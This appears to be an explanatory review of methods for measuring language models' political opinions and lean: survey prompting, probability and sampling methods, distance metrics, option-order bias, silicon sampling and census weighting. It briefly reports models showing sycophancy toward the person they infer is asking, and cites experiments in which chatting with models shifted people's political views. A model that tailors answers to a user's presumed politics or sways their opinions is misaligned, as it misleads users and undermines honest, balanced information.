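# Matching language models' political opinions to a population, and measuring political lean after fine-tuning

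## What it means for a language model to have political opinions

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often give answers to political questions that lean to one side. Researchers study this lean with methods from opinion polling. They ask a model survey questions, count its answers, and compare the counts with a neutral point or with the answers of a real population. One task is to make a model's answers match a population's, so that the model can stand in for survey respondents. The other is to measure a model's political position and how further training changes it. Both tasks need a definition of a model's "opinion", and the literature uses that word for several things.

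### Who consults chatbots about elections

Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reported an October 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of U.S. adults said they were using chatbots to find information about that year's elections. About half of adults use chatbots for some purpose. Adults under 50 were more likely to seek election information this way than older adults (11% against 4%), according to a news report on the same survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Of the 8%, 76% wanted candidates' positions and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. In May, caucusai (2026), in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, had found that 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. That figure is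 higher, but it measures registered voters' intentions rather than all adults' reported use.

In an April poll, Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), about 63% of adults were not comfortable using a chatbot to help decide on a candidate. Yet chatbots do recommend candidates, McQue (2026) reported on the eve of the midterms in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Readers would have trouble spotting a slant in the answers. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) that companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models, so outsiders can hardly know which biases shape the output. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, cite recent experiments in which talking with a language model changed people's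 political attitudes. They also note that in July 2025 the White House demanded "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors, although there was no settled account of what neutral means.

### How a poll works

Researchers who test models reuse most of the parts of a poll like the Pew survey. A pollster learns about a large group, the population, by questioning a random sample of its members. The sample is drawn at random so that it represents the population (Pew Research Center, 2024). In the Pew survey, the population was all U.S. adults, and the sample was 5,273 members of the American Trends Panel, a standing group of randomly selected adults. Polls of this kind mostly offer fixed answer options, which makes answers easy to count. The opinion distribution is the share of answers that each option receives.

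Raw counts would be misleading because some groups are more likely to respond than others. Pew also interviewed extra Asian adults and extra adults under 30 to get enough of them to analyse. Pollsters correct these imbalances by weighting the responses. According to a Public Wise guide to reading polls, they compare the respondents with what they know about the population. They then count each member of an over-represented group as less than one person and each member of an under-represented group as more than one.

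Pew's results depend heavily on weighting because its cumulative response rate, which accounts for refusals at recruitment and later dropout from the panel, was 3%. Weights can only fix imbalances in traits for which the pollster has population figures. If people who agree to join a panel hold different views from otherwise similar people who decline, weighting won't remove that error. The published margin of error doesn't include it either, since it covers only the chance variation from drawing a sample. That margin was plus or minus 1.5 percentage points for the full sample and 5.7 points for the 427 respondents who used chatbots for election information.

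### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. If *c* is the text in front of the answer, known as the prompt, then the probability of an answer made up of the tokens $w_1$ to $w_n$ is

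$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid c)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid c, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

Every factor on the right depends on *c*, so changing the prompt can change the answer. The draw is also random, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. A researcher who asks a model the same multiple-choice question a hundred times therefore gets an opinion distribution for the model, in the same form as a poll's. But a 60/40 split from a model comes from variation in one system's draws, whereas the same split in a poll comes from different people, most of whom would repeat their answer tomorrow.

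Developers produce a base model through pre-training, in which they adjust the network until it predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of documents. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting the next post in a web forum requires simulating the people who write there, including their goals and dispositions. A base model can therefore continue a political thread as a socialist or a libertarian would, depending on which the thread makes more likely.

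Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Post-training is everything the developer does to the model after the base stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists its main techniques, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs people prefer and penalises those they dislike. Post-training turns a text predictor into a chatbot with a recognisable manner.

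In this field, a language model's opinion is a regularity in what it outputs under a stated prompt. Researchers can measure this without settling whether the output reflects any conviction. Marks and colleagues take up the question of belief in an essay written at the AI company Anthropic. They treat the chatbot as one character, "the Assistant", among the many that the network can simulate. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs to the network but sensible to attribute them to the character, though they are unsure how complete this picture is.

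### Default answers, persona answers and requested text

The default answer is what a model produces when the prompt contains the question and no instruction about whom to imitate. It comes closest to what people mean by "the model's own view", but even a plain prompt carries information that can affect the answer. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) concludes that standard tests partly measure sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with the user, towards the sort of person who would ask such questions. It compares this to interviewer effects in polling, where respondents answer differently depending on who seems to be asking. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports a related effect, in which an explicit reminder that the task was a political test moved most runs slightly closer to the centre. The study attributes this to framing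 and does not claim that the models had become more neutral.

A persona answer is a model's reply to a prompt to answer as a particular person, such as a retired nurse in Ohio who votes Republican. A model given such a prompt is a simulated respondent, and a set of these respondents is a simulated sample, which the literature calls a "silicon sample". Persona answers measure how well a model reproduces a group, so a model with a strong lean of its own could in principle give excellent ones. They can still provide evidence about the model's default lean. *MillStone* (2025) recounts that Motoki and colleagues found in 2024 that a model's default answers largely correlated with its answers in the persona of a Democrat.

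A model can also show political slant in text it writes on request, such as essays, speeches and letters to an editor. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models on propositions from the Swedish election of 2026. When the request named a side, the models nearly always took it. For every model, at least half of the texts took the requested side on 97% or more of the propositions. When the request left the side open, the models differed. GPT wrote mostly balanced or ambivalent text on 77 issues, while Grok was the model that most often wrote only supportive text. Supportive means in favour of the proposition as worded, and the propositions point in various political directions, so these results don't measure left-right lean. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) concludes that tests built on one-sided writing requests mostly measure compliance with an instruction.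 The slant of requested text is informative about the model when the user has not chosen a side, or when a researcher requests both sides and compares their quality.

One model can score quite differently on the three measures. It might refuse to state a view, imitate voters of either party convincingly, and still write better speeches for one party.

### Three standards for calling a model biased

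Political lean is the direction and size of a model's departure from a stated neutral point or reference population, on a stated test. The reference point needs to be stated because researchers disagree about which one to use.

Many studies measure distance from a midpoint. Popular quizzes such as the Political Compass Test do this, and Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, give a more careful version. They label each statement in a questionnaire as left or right. For each side they take the share of valid answers that agree with its statements and subtract the share that disagree:

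$$\text{Bias}_{d} = P_{\text{agree},d} - P_{\text{disagree},d}, \qquad \text{Total} = \frac{\text{Bias}_{\text{right}} - \text{Bias}_{\text{left}}}{2}.$$

The total runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Output that accepts every left statement and rejects every right one scores −1. Output that accepts every statement on both sides scores 0, and so does output that is neutral throughout. Faulborn and colleagues intend this, because political science treats an ideology as a set of connected and stable ideas, and a model that argues for both sides has no position to place on the scale. However, a total of 0 doesn't distinguish a model that argues for both sides from one that stays neutral.

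Other studies measure how far a model's opinions are from those of a population, using a reference distribution that usually comes from a census or a large survey. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023) describes an early tool of this kind, OpinionQA, which Shibani Santurkar and colleagues built from nearly 1,500 questions that Pew had put to its American Trends Panel. It compares a model's opinion distribution with those of the U.S. public and 60 demographic groups. Some models at the time showed more than 99% approval of President Joe Biden, while polls were far more mixed. By this standard, failing to reflect the public's disagreement is as much a fault as leaning toward one side. Researchers must also choose which population to use, since a model that matches the whole country will not match most of the groups within it. Santurkar did not propose the public's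 views as a target, and said that OpinionQA is "not a benchmark that should be optimized".

A third approach tests for equal treatment of opposing sides. The tester gives the model two mirrored requests, one for each side, and looks for differences in the responses. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), the evaluator is told to give a score from 0 (symmetric treatment) to 2 (clear or frequent bias), along with the direction of the bias. One sign of bias is choosing the most embarrassing examples from only one side. Stray and colleagues instead judge neutrality by readers' approval. They define a neutral response as one that both sides approve of equally, and as highly as that equality allows. A refusal may show no slant and still fail their test, because readers on both sides may dislike it.

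### One question, several verdicts

Stray and colleagues use the question "Should abortion be legal?", which can be answered "legal in all or most cases" or "illegal in all or most cases". As an invented example, suppose the public splits 60 to 40 in favour of "legal". A researcher asks four models the question a hundred times each, then asks each model for one essay arguing each side. The midpoint column uses Faulborn and colleagues' formula, with "legal" as the left answer and "illegal" answers counted as disagreement.

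| Model's output | Midpoint score | Gap from the public | Treatment of the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 60 legal, 40 illegal; essays equally good | −0.2 (left) | none | equal |
| B: 50 legal, 50 illegal; essays equally good | 0 | 10 points | equal |
| C: 60 legal, 40 illegal; warnings only on the "illegal" essay | −0.2 (left) | none | unequal |
| D: refuses the question and both essays | 0, if refusals count as neutral | no answers to compare | equal |

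Model A matches the public and leans left of the midpoint, while Model B sits on the midpoint and misrepresents the public. No model could both match the public and sit on the midpoint on this question, because the public itself is lopsided. Model C matches the public as well as Model A does, and a survey-style test would never reveal the warnings.

Stray and colleagues had GPT write balanced responses with one short paragraph for each side of an issue. Averaged over 20 issues, readers' approval of these responses was less than 10% below their approval of text that took their own side, but on abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26%. The researchers attribute such drops to readers who objected to including the other side at all.

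According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and argued that no institution can achieve all three at once. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) extends the argument to AI developers. It argues that they can only approximate neutrality, because every response to a political topic, including silence, takes some position. Stray and colleagues add that researchers who use a test's zero point or the public's answers as a yardstick do not argue that either is neutral. Readers therefore learn little from the claim that a model "is biased" unless they know which standard was used.

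### What each task measures

Studies that try to match a model's opinions to a population's mostly have the model answer as different personas, then compare its answers with a reference distribution. The match succeeds if the answers reproduce the public's divisions, including views that a company would not want its chatbot to express unprompted. These studies also use pollsters' survey weights, and some retrain the model on survey data.

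Studies of political lean after fine-tuning use the model's default answers or open-ended writing. The researcher gives the model the same test before and after fine-tuning and subtracts one score from the other. The difference doesn't depend on where the test places its zero point, so a claim that a model moved left is easier to defend than a claim that it is on the left. This method assumes that an unchanged model would get the same score both times.

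## Reading an opinion distribution from a model's answers

In the abortion example, the researcher gets a model's opinion distribution by asking one question a hundred times and counting the answers. Researchers also read the distribution from the model's token probabilities, ask the model to state percentages, or sort its free-text answers into categories. These methods often give different distributions for the same model and question, so findings about a model's opinions depend partly on the method.

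### Ways to obtain a distribution

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used next-token probabilities when they built OpinionQA, and many later studies copied this method. The prompt contains a survey question with lettered options and stops where the answer should begin. The researcher looks up each letter's probability as the next token, ignores all other tokens, and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. Santurkar and colleagues leave the refusal option out of the rescaling and report it separately, as a share of the total probability on all the letters.

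Suppose a model gives 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 to the letters A to D, 0.20 to E ("Refused"), and the remaining 0.20 to words such as "I" or "My". The opinion distribution is then (0.50, 0.25, 0.17, 0.08), and the refusal rate is 0.20/0.80, or 25%. Both calculations leave out the 0.20 on other words, even though those words might have begun a refusal or a qualified answer.

This method needs only one query per question and has no sampling noise. But it requires access to the probabilities, which commercial services often withhold or return only for the most likely tokens. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant that scores the full text of each option, such as "A. Strongly agree", by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, then rescales the scores across options.

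Repeated sampling requires only the model's text output, so it works with any model, but rare opinions take many runs to show up. Shen and colleagues calculate that an option with a 10% probability has an 81% chance of never appearing in five runs at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature is a sampling setting that favours more likely tokens when it is below 1. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to 1. With two options at 10% and 90%, a temperature of 0.7 reduces the smaller one to about 4%.

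Running a prompt again adds little when a model almost always gives the same answer. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) gave three models the profiles of 340 respondents to the 2022 General Social Survey and asked for each person's answers to two questions about vaccines. They ran every prompt ten times at a temperature of 0.2. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when all runs match, was at least 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. For GPT-5.4-mini it was 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other. The low temperature explains some of the repetition. With models this repetitive, variety has to come from the prompts, which is one reason to have a model answer in the role of many different people.

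A researcher can instead ask the model what percentage of Republicans, for example, would choose each option. The literature calls the reply a verbalised distribution. This method needs a model that follows formatting instructions, and it changes the task, because the model estimates other people's answers instead of giving its own. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) calls this method estimation and uses "emulation" for building a distribution from individual responses.

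For emulation, they used free-text responses. Their base models continued an interview transcript in which the participant had already mentioned, for example, being a Democrat, while the post-trained models were instructed to simulate such a person. Neither prompt included answer options. They collected 100 responses per question, and a second language model assigned each one to a survey option or marked it unusable. Free text avoids any preference for particular option letters, but the coding step introduces errors. The coding model agreed with a human annotator on 74% of 200 responses, and it could assign only 79% to 87% of the base models' responses to an option.

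### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Once the researcher has a model distribution *M* and a human reference distribution *H* over the same *N* options, the comparison needs a measure of distance. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\text{TV}(H,M)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|H(i)-M(i)|.$$

It equals the share of answers that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, and runs from 0 to 1. Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the two distributions by ratio:

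$$\text{KL}(M\,\|\,H)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}M(i)\,\log\frac{M(i)}{H(i)}.$$

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit. Swapping *M* and *H* generally changes the value. The swapped divergence is infinite if the model never picks an option that some people chose, which often happens with real models.

Both measures ignore the order of the options. Santurkar and colleagues point out the trouble this causes on a scale from "A great deal" to "Not at all". If every human answers "A great deal", a model that always answers "A fair amount" is as wrong, by total variation, as one that always answers "Not at all". They therefore chose the 1-Wasserstein distance, WD, which counts how many answers have to move and how many steps each has to go. For options one step apart it is the sum of the gaps between the two running totals:

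$$\text{WD}(H,M)=\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\left|\sum_{j=1}^{i}\big(H(j)-M(j)\big)\right|.$$

The largest possible value is *N* − 1, when all the humans stand at one end of the scale and the model at the other. Dividing by it and subtracting from 1 gives the alignment score, averaged over a set of questions *Q*:

$$\text{Alignment}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{\text{WD}_q}{N_q-1}\right).$$

A score of 1 means a perfect match. Some options don't fit on a scale, so Santurkar and colleagues leave out refusals and place a final hedging option, such as "About the same", at the average position of the other options.

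In this example, humans answer a four-option question with shares of (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Model A gives the same shares in reverse, and Model B always picks the second option. The running totals are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 for the humans and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for Model A. The gaps between them are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to a WD of 1.0. For Model B, the gaps are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, so the WD is 0.8. The last row adds a model that spreads its answers equally across the four options.

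| Output | Distribution | WD | Alignment | Total variation | KL(M‖H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.4 | 0.46 |
| Model B | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.7 | 1.20 |
| Equal shares | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.2 | 0.12 |

Model B scores better than Model A on alignment but much worse on total variation and KL. Model B always picks option 2, and it scores well on alignment because most of the humans chose that option or one next to it. Among models that always give the same answer, the one that gives the median human answer always gets the highest alignment. Giving every option an equal share beats both models on every measure, although it uses no information about the question.

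An alignment of 0.8 therefore means little without a baseline. On the 59 Pew questions that Grief-Albert and colleagues used, assigning equal shares to all the options gave an average WD of 0.58, which corresponds to an alignment of 0.81. Huang and Lee's results show the same weakness with a current model. When asked whether vaccines are safe, 70% of the respondents agreed, 26% chose the neutral option and 4% disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that all 340 people would choose one of the two "agree" categories. Its WD was 0.67, which on a five-point scale is an alignment of 0.83. The failure is clearer in another measure that Huang and Lee report, the variance of the predictions divided by the variance of the real answers. This ratio was 0.26, where 1 would mean equal variance.

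### How far the methods disagree

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested letter probabilities by telling a model how likely a biased coin was to land heads and asking it to simulate a flip. The probabilities the model assigned to "H" and "T" were far from the odds it was given. It came much closer when it wrote a string of 30 flips or stated the odds as percentages.

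The three methods ranked the same on survey questions. GPT-4's average total variation distance from human groups was 0.55 for letter probabilities, 0.28 for a string of 30 sampled answers and 0.23 for stated percentages. Giving every option an equal share scored 0.36, so a researcher using only letter probabilities would have concluded that GPT-4 had no useful knowledge of these groups. The letter probabilities were too concentrated on one or two options. Flattening them with a higher temperature reduced GPT-4's distance to 0.27, but Llama 3 70B's was still 0.47 after the same adjustment.

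Grief-Albert and colleagues found a similar gap in newer models and traced part of it to post-training. They compared three base models with their post-trained versions. The post-trained Olmo 3.1 32B had an average total variation of 0.19 when it stated percentages and 0.43 when it answered in free text as individuals. The base version had averages of 0.22 and 0.27. Post-trained models repeated much the same response, and their responses were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' were, measured by shared two-word sequences. Claude Opus 4.6, which they tested only on stated percentages, did best of all, with an average of 0.14. Developers of the leading commercial models do not release the base versions, so outsiders cannot check whether the pattern holds for those models.

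The largest comparison, *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025), used eight methods and ten open-weight models to simulate 32 million answers to four political surveys from the United States and Germany. Percentages stated by the model matched groups' answers best overall. For vote choice in the 2025 German election, they reduced total variation distance by about 0.30 compared with first-token probabilities, but for the 2016 U.S. election the difference was not significant. Forcing the model to output one valid option worked better for predicting an individual's answer. Letting models reason before answering did not consistently improve results.

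Percentages stated by a model can also be inaccurate. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, studied questions that let respondents tick several options. When simulated respondents ticked options directly, 66 of 128 model-option pairs received no ticks from panels of up to 500. With two of the five models, no simulated respondent reported visiting an emergency room, though 22% of real respondents did. When the same simulated respondents were asked for the probability of each option, no pair remained at zero. But on a German question with a limit of two choices, two models' probabilities added up to 620 and 760 percentage points, compared with 192 for real respondents.

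Doudkin also asked the models directly for the population's percentages, without simulating respondents. The average error was 6.3 points, compared with 12.4 for the simulated panels that ticked options. A close match to a published poll is therefore poor evidence that a model has simulated the poll's respondents, since rough knowledge of the poll's results can also produce a close match.

This knowledge can also be out of date. Bradshaw, Miller and Warnick (2024), in *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I*, asked a model for each candidate's vote share by state and read the token probabilities over the possible percentages. The average error was under half a percentage point for the 2020 election, which the training data covered. For 2024, the same procedure gave Kamala Harris, who lost, a 95% chance of winning.

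Stated percentages suit a researcher who wants the best guess at a group's opinion. As with persona answers, a close match to the group is weak evidence of the model's own lean. Sampled text is better for measuring that lean because it is closer to what users see.

### Preference for letters and positions

Multiple-choice methods assume that a model responds to what the options mean. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested this on 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They took 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the U.S. Census Bureau runs every year, and read the models' answers from letter probabilities. Their reference was the answers of about 3.2 million people. They then shuffled the options, keeping the letters in alphabetical order, and averaged over the possible orders (or over a sample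 of them where there were too many). If only meaning mattered, each letter would come up equally often. They defined A-bias as the departure from that:

$$\text{A-bias}_q=P(\text{model picks "A" on } q)-\frac{1}{N_q}.$$

Every model had a substantial bias toward the answer labeled "A", strongest in models of a few billion parameters or fewer. Reversing the order of "male" and "female" could make GPT-2 seem to represent a population with far too many women. The spread of a model's answers also hardly depended on the question. People's answers split almost evenly on sex and are overwhelmingly "No" on whether they gave birth in the past year, but a given model's answers were about as varied on both questions.

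Averaging over the orders removed the bias and made the base models' answers almost uniform on every question. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more but were not consistently closer to the census. Even GPT-4, the best match, was closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

This undermines comparisons between groups. A model that spreads its answers equally has an alignment of 0.83 with the humans in the worked example, but 0.97 with a group that answers (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3), only because the second group is more evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the census data and in the opinion surveys behind OpinionQA. The groups that Santurkar and colleagues had found base models to match best, such as moderates and people on lower incomes, were those whose answers were closest to uniform. Santurkar and colleagues had reported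 that their results held when they reordered the options, but this does not rule out the explanation, because the pattern appears with and without reordering.

The census questions are an odd test because a model has no sex or health insurance, so an even split between the options is a reasonable response. The models are also old, and the result concerns the probabilities of answer letters. Huang and Lee's models, which answered in text as particular people, had the opposite fault, in that their answers were concentrated on a few options.

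### Option order in newer models

Later models still tend to pick options in certain positions, though the size and direction of this bias vary. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, put 62 World Values Survey questions to nine models, 25 times for each version of a question. All nine picked an option more often when it came last than when it came first. The increase ranged from 5% to more than twentyfold (in Llama 3.1 8B). Larger models were less affected. When the options were reversed, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave exactly the same distribution on 69% of the questions, Llama 3.3 70B on half, and Llama 3.2 1B on none. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) also reports a bias towards later options, which shifted average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 and could easily be mistaken for a political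 difference.

In other tests, the direction of the preference varied. In *SCOPE* (2025), Llama models and several versions of ChatGPT favoured the first option on four-option items, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured the last. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order effects in recent models, except in GPT-5-mini, whose preference reversed with the format of the reply. It leaned towards the last-listed option by up to 23 percentage points in yes/no replies, and towards the first-listed by up to 16 points when it restated its view in its own words.

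Option order seems to matter much less when a question has a right answer. In *Maya a1* (2026), Gemma 4 31B got at least 96% of items right on classification tasks such as naming a text's sentiment, and rotating the options changed its choice on at most 2.4% of items. This is probably because position affects a model's choice mainly when the content of the options doesn't clearly favor one answer, which is common with opinion questions. If so, good results on factual tests don't show that a model's survey answers are stable.

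The method for reading a model's answers also affects how consistent they are. Ahnert and colleagues reversed the options and switched between letters and full text, then measured whether the simulated respondents still gave the same answers, using Fleiss's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Among models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, kappa was 0.27 for first-token probabilities, 0.60 for stated percentages, 0.74 for a forced choice of one option and 0.76 for free text sorted afterwards. Among the smallest models, no method scored above 0.34.

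Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) review the possible remedies in *GYROval*. Earlier work by Zheng and colleagues traced much of the problem to the option letters, and removing them reduced the imbalance. Neither telling a model that the options are in random order nor asking it to reason step by step fixed the problem. Didenko and colleagues conclude that, for commercial models that return only text, researchers have to vary the order of the options and average the results. Rotating *k* options through every position takes *k* versions of each question, whereas trying every possible order takes *k*!, or 120 versions for five options. In an earlier experiment they cite, judgements were slightly more accurate when researchers used part of a fixed budget for reordering than when they used all of it to repeat the same prompt.

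In their own test of cultural values in twenty models, scores moved by more than 20% of the scale when they changed the topic, the assigned role or other conditions, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. This suggests that claims about which of two models is more traditional are safer than claims about where either one falls on the scale.

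## Weighting simulated respondents to match a census

A country's opinion on a question depends on how each group answers and how large each group is. Researchers who simulate a population with a language model divide the problem in the same way. If *V* is an answer, such as a vote, and *B* is a person's background, such as a combination of age, sex and education, then

$$P(V)=\sum_{B}P(V\mid B)\,P(B).$$

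The model, answering as a persona with background *B*, supplies *P*(*V*|*B*), the probability of answer *V* given that background. A census or a large survey supplies *P*(*B*), the share of the population with that background. The equation is always true, so apart from sampling noise, any error in the result comes from one of these two factors, and weighting corrects only *P*(*B*).

### Silicon sampling

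In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) used this identity to introduce silicon sampling. A model trained on internet text has its own implicit *P*(*B*), which differs from the public's because the people who write online are not a cross-section of the public. Without a persona, the model's answer is therefore averaged over the wrong mix of people. To correct this, they drew the backgrounds from a nationally representative survey. The method still requires the model to reproduce the links between background and opinion found in real groups, a property they named algorithmic fidelity.

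The researchers tested GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020, on the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of U.S. voters. For each respondent in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 surveys, they wrote a short first-person backstory from up to ten of the person's answers. These covered race, gender, age, state, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance, feelings about the flag, and whether the person discussed politics with family and friends. Each backstory ended with an unfinished sentence about whom the person had voted for. The researchers added up the next-token probabilities of words that referred to each candidate, such as "Trump", "Donald" and "Republican", and ignored all other words. They then recorded the simulated respondent's vote as going to the candidate with more than half of the remaining probability.

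| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, ANES | Same vote as the real person | Same vote, independents only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% | 62% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% | 53% |

Argyle and colleagues emphasised the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each yes/no variable comes from splitting a continuous scale at a cut-off. It was 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 in the three elections. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was lower, at 0.69, 0.73 and 0.77. GPT-3 matched individuals best in 2020, but it also made its largest error in the overall result that year, missing by six points. Its training data ended in 2019, which may explain some of that error.

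Much of the agreement between simulated and real votes came from party affiliation. The two matched for 97% of strong partisans in every election, but for independents the simulated vote was not much better than chance. When the researchers removed items from the 2016 backstories, GPT-3 could predict votes from either party or ideology, though party was the better predictor. A model from the GPT-Neo family with 6 billion parameters did nearly as well as GPT-3, which has 175 billion, suggesting that the task was fairly easy once the backstory named a party.

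The U.S. census doesn't ask about party or ideology, the most useful traits for weighting simulated respondents. A researcher who weights to census figures must either leave these traits out or take their population shares from another survey, which has its own errors.

The same study also tested whether GPT-3 reproduced the relationships between answers. The prompt contained a mock interview with a respondent's real answers to eleven questions, and GPT-3 supplied the twelfth. The researchers then used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how strongly each pair of answers was associated. On average, GPT-3's values were only 0.026 lower than those in the human data. This is a stricter test than comparing vote totals, although errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average difference.

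### Random silicon sampling

Argyle and colleagues copied the backgrounds of people who had already taken a survey. Someone who wants to simulate a survey before running it has no such list. Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Random Silicon Sampling*, therefore used only the share of the group with each trait. For each simulated respondent, their software draws a race according to the published shares, then a gender, an age and so on for eight traits. GPT-3.5 receives the resulting description and answers the question. Because each draw ignores the others, the method replaces the true distribution of backgrounds with a product:

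$$P(B)\approx\prod_{k=1}^{8}P(B_k).$$

Drawing each trait independently produces too many simulated respondents with unusual combinations of traits. If 45% of a group are Democrats and 35% are conservatives, about 16% of the simulated sample will be conservative Democrats, although few real Democrats call themselves conservative.

The simulated vote was nonetheless close to the real one. Over ten runs of 5,441 simulated respondents, Joe Biden received an average of 57.4%, compared with about 59% among the real ANES respondents. When Sun and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the real combinations of traits, Biden received 55.6%. The less realistic sample came closer, most likely because some of its errors cancelled out. The simulation was too uniform within each party, with 99.96% of simulated Democrats voting for Biden and 99.22% of simulated Republicans voting for Donald Trump. The result therefore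 depended largely on the party shares the researchers had supplied.

Of ten questions about political issues, only the one on income inequality had a simulated distribution that was statistically indistinguishable from the real one. When asked whether growing racial diversity makes the United States a better place to live, 54% of white and 55% of black real respondents said it did, compared with 87% and 98% of simulated ones. Sun and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's training to avoid harmful statements pushed it towards inoffensive answers. No weighting of these two groups could bring the simulated figure below 87%, because a weighted average can't be lower than its lowest component.

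### Poststratification

Poststratification corrects a sample whose mix of backgrounds differs from the population's. *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) sets out the usual notation. The researcher divides the population into cells, such as women aged 30 to 39 with a degree. Cell *s* contains $N_s$ of the *N* people in the population and $n_s$ of the *n* people in the sample. Everyone in the cell gets the weight

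$$w_s=\frac{N_s/N}{n_s/n},$$

which is the cell's population share divided by its sample share. If $\bar{y}_s$ is the average answer in the cell, the weighted estimate is

$$\hat{\mu}=\sum_s\frac{N_s}{N}\,\bar{y}_s.$$

The weight is undefined for a cell with no respondents. A pollster has to merge such a cell with a neighbouring one, but a researcher using a language model can generate respondents to fill it. A researcher who creates the personas can also match the census proportions from the start and skip weighting. Weights are useful mainly for ready-made sets of personas and for simulations that copy an unrepresentative survey.

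In the following invented example, a researcher simulates support for a policy. Too many of the simulated respondents have degrees.

| | No degree | Degree | Total support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of population | 60% | 40% | |
| Share of simulated sample | 30% | 70% | |
| Simulated support | 40% | 60% | 54% raw, 48% weighted |
| True support | 50% | 55% | 52% |

In the simulated sample, 30% of respondents have no degree and 70% have one. Support is 40% in the first group and 60% in the second, so the raw estimate is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 54%. In the census, 60% of people have no degree and 40% have one. Poststratification therefore gives respondents without a degree a weight of 0.6/0.3 = 2 and those with a degree a weight of 0.4/0.7 = 0.57, which changes the estimate to 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 48%. True support is 50% among people without a degree and 55% among people with one, or 0.6 ×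 50 + 0.4 × 55 = 52% overall. Weighting the sample to match the census on education doubles the error from 2 points to 4.

To see why, let $p_s$ be a cell's share of the population and $q_s$ its share of the simulated sample. Let $m_s$ be the model's average answer in the cell and $h_s$ the true human average. The error of the raw estimate then splits into two parts:

$$\sum_s q_s m_s-\sum_s p_s h_s=\underbrace{\sum_s (q_s-p_s)\,m_s}_{\text{composition error}}+\underbrace{\sum_s p_s\,(m_s-h_s)}_{\text{within-cell error}}.$$

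In the example, the composition error is −0.3 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 = +6 points, and the within-cell error is 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 5 = −4 points. They partly cancel, leaving a total error of +2 points. Poststratification removes only the composition error, so the total error becomes −4 points.

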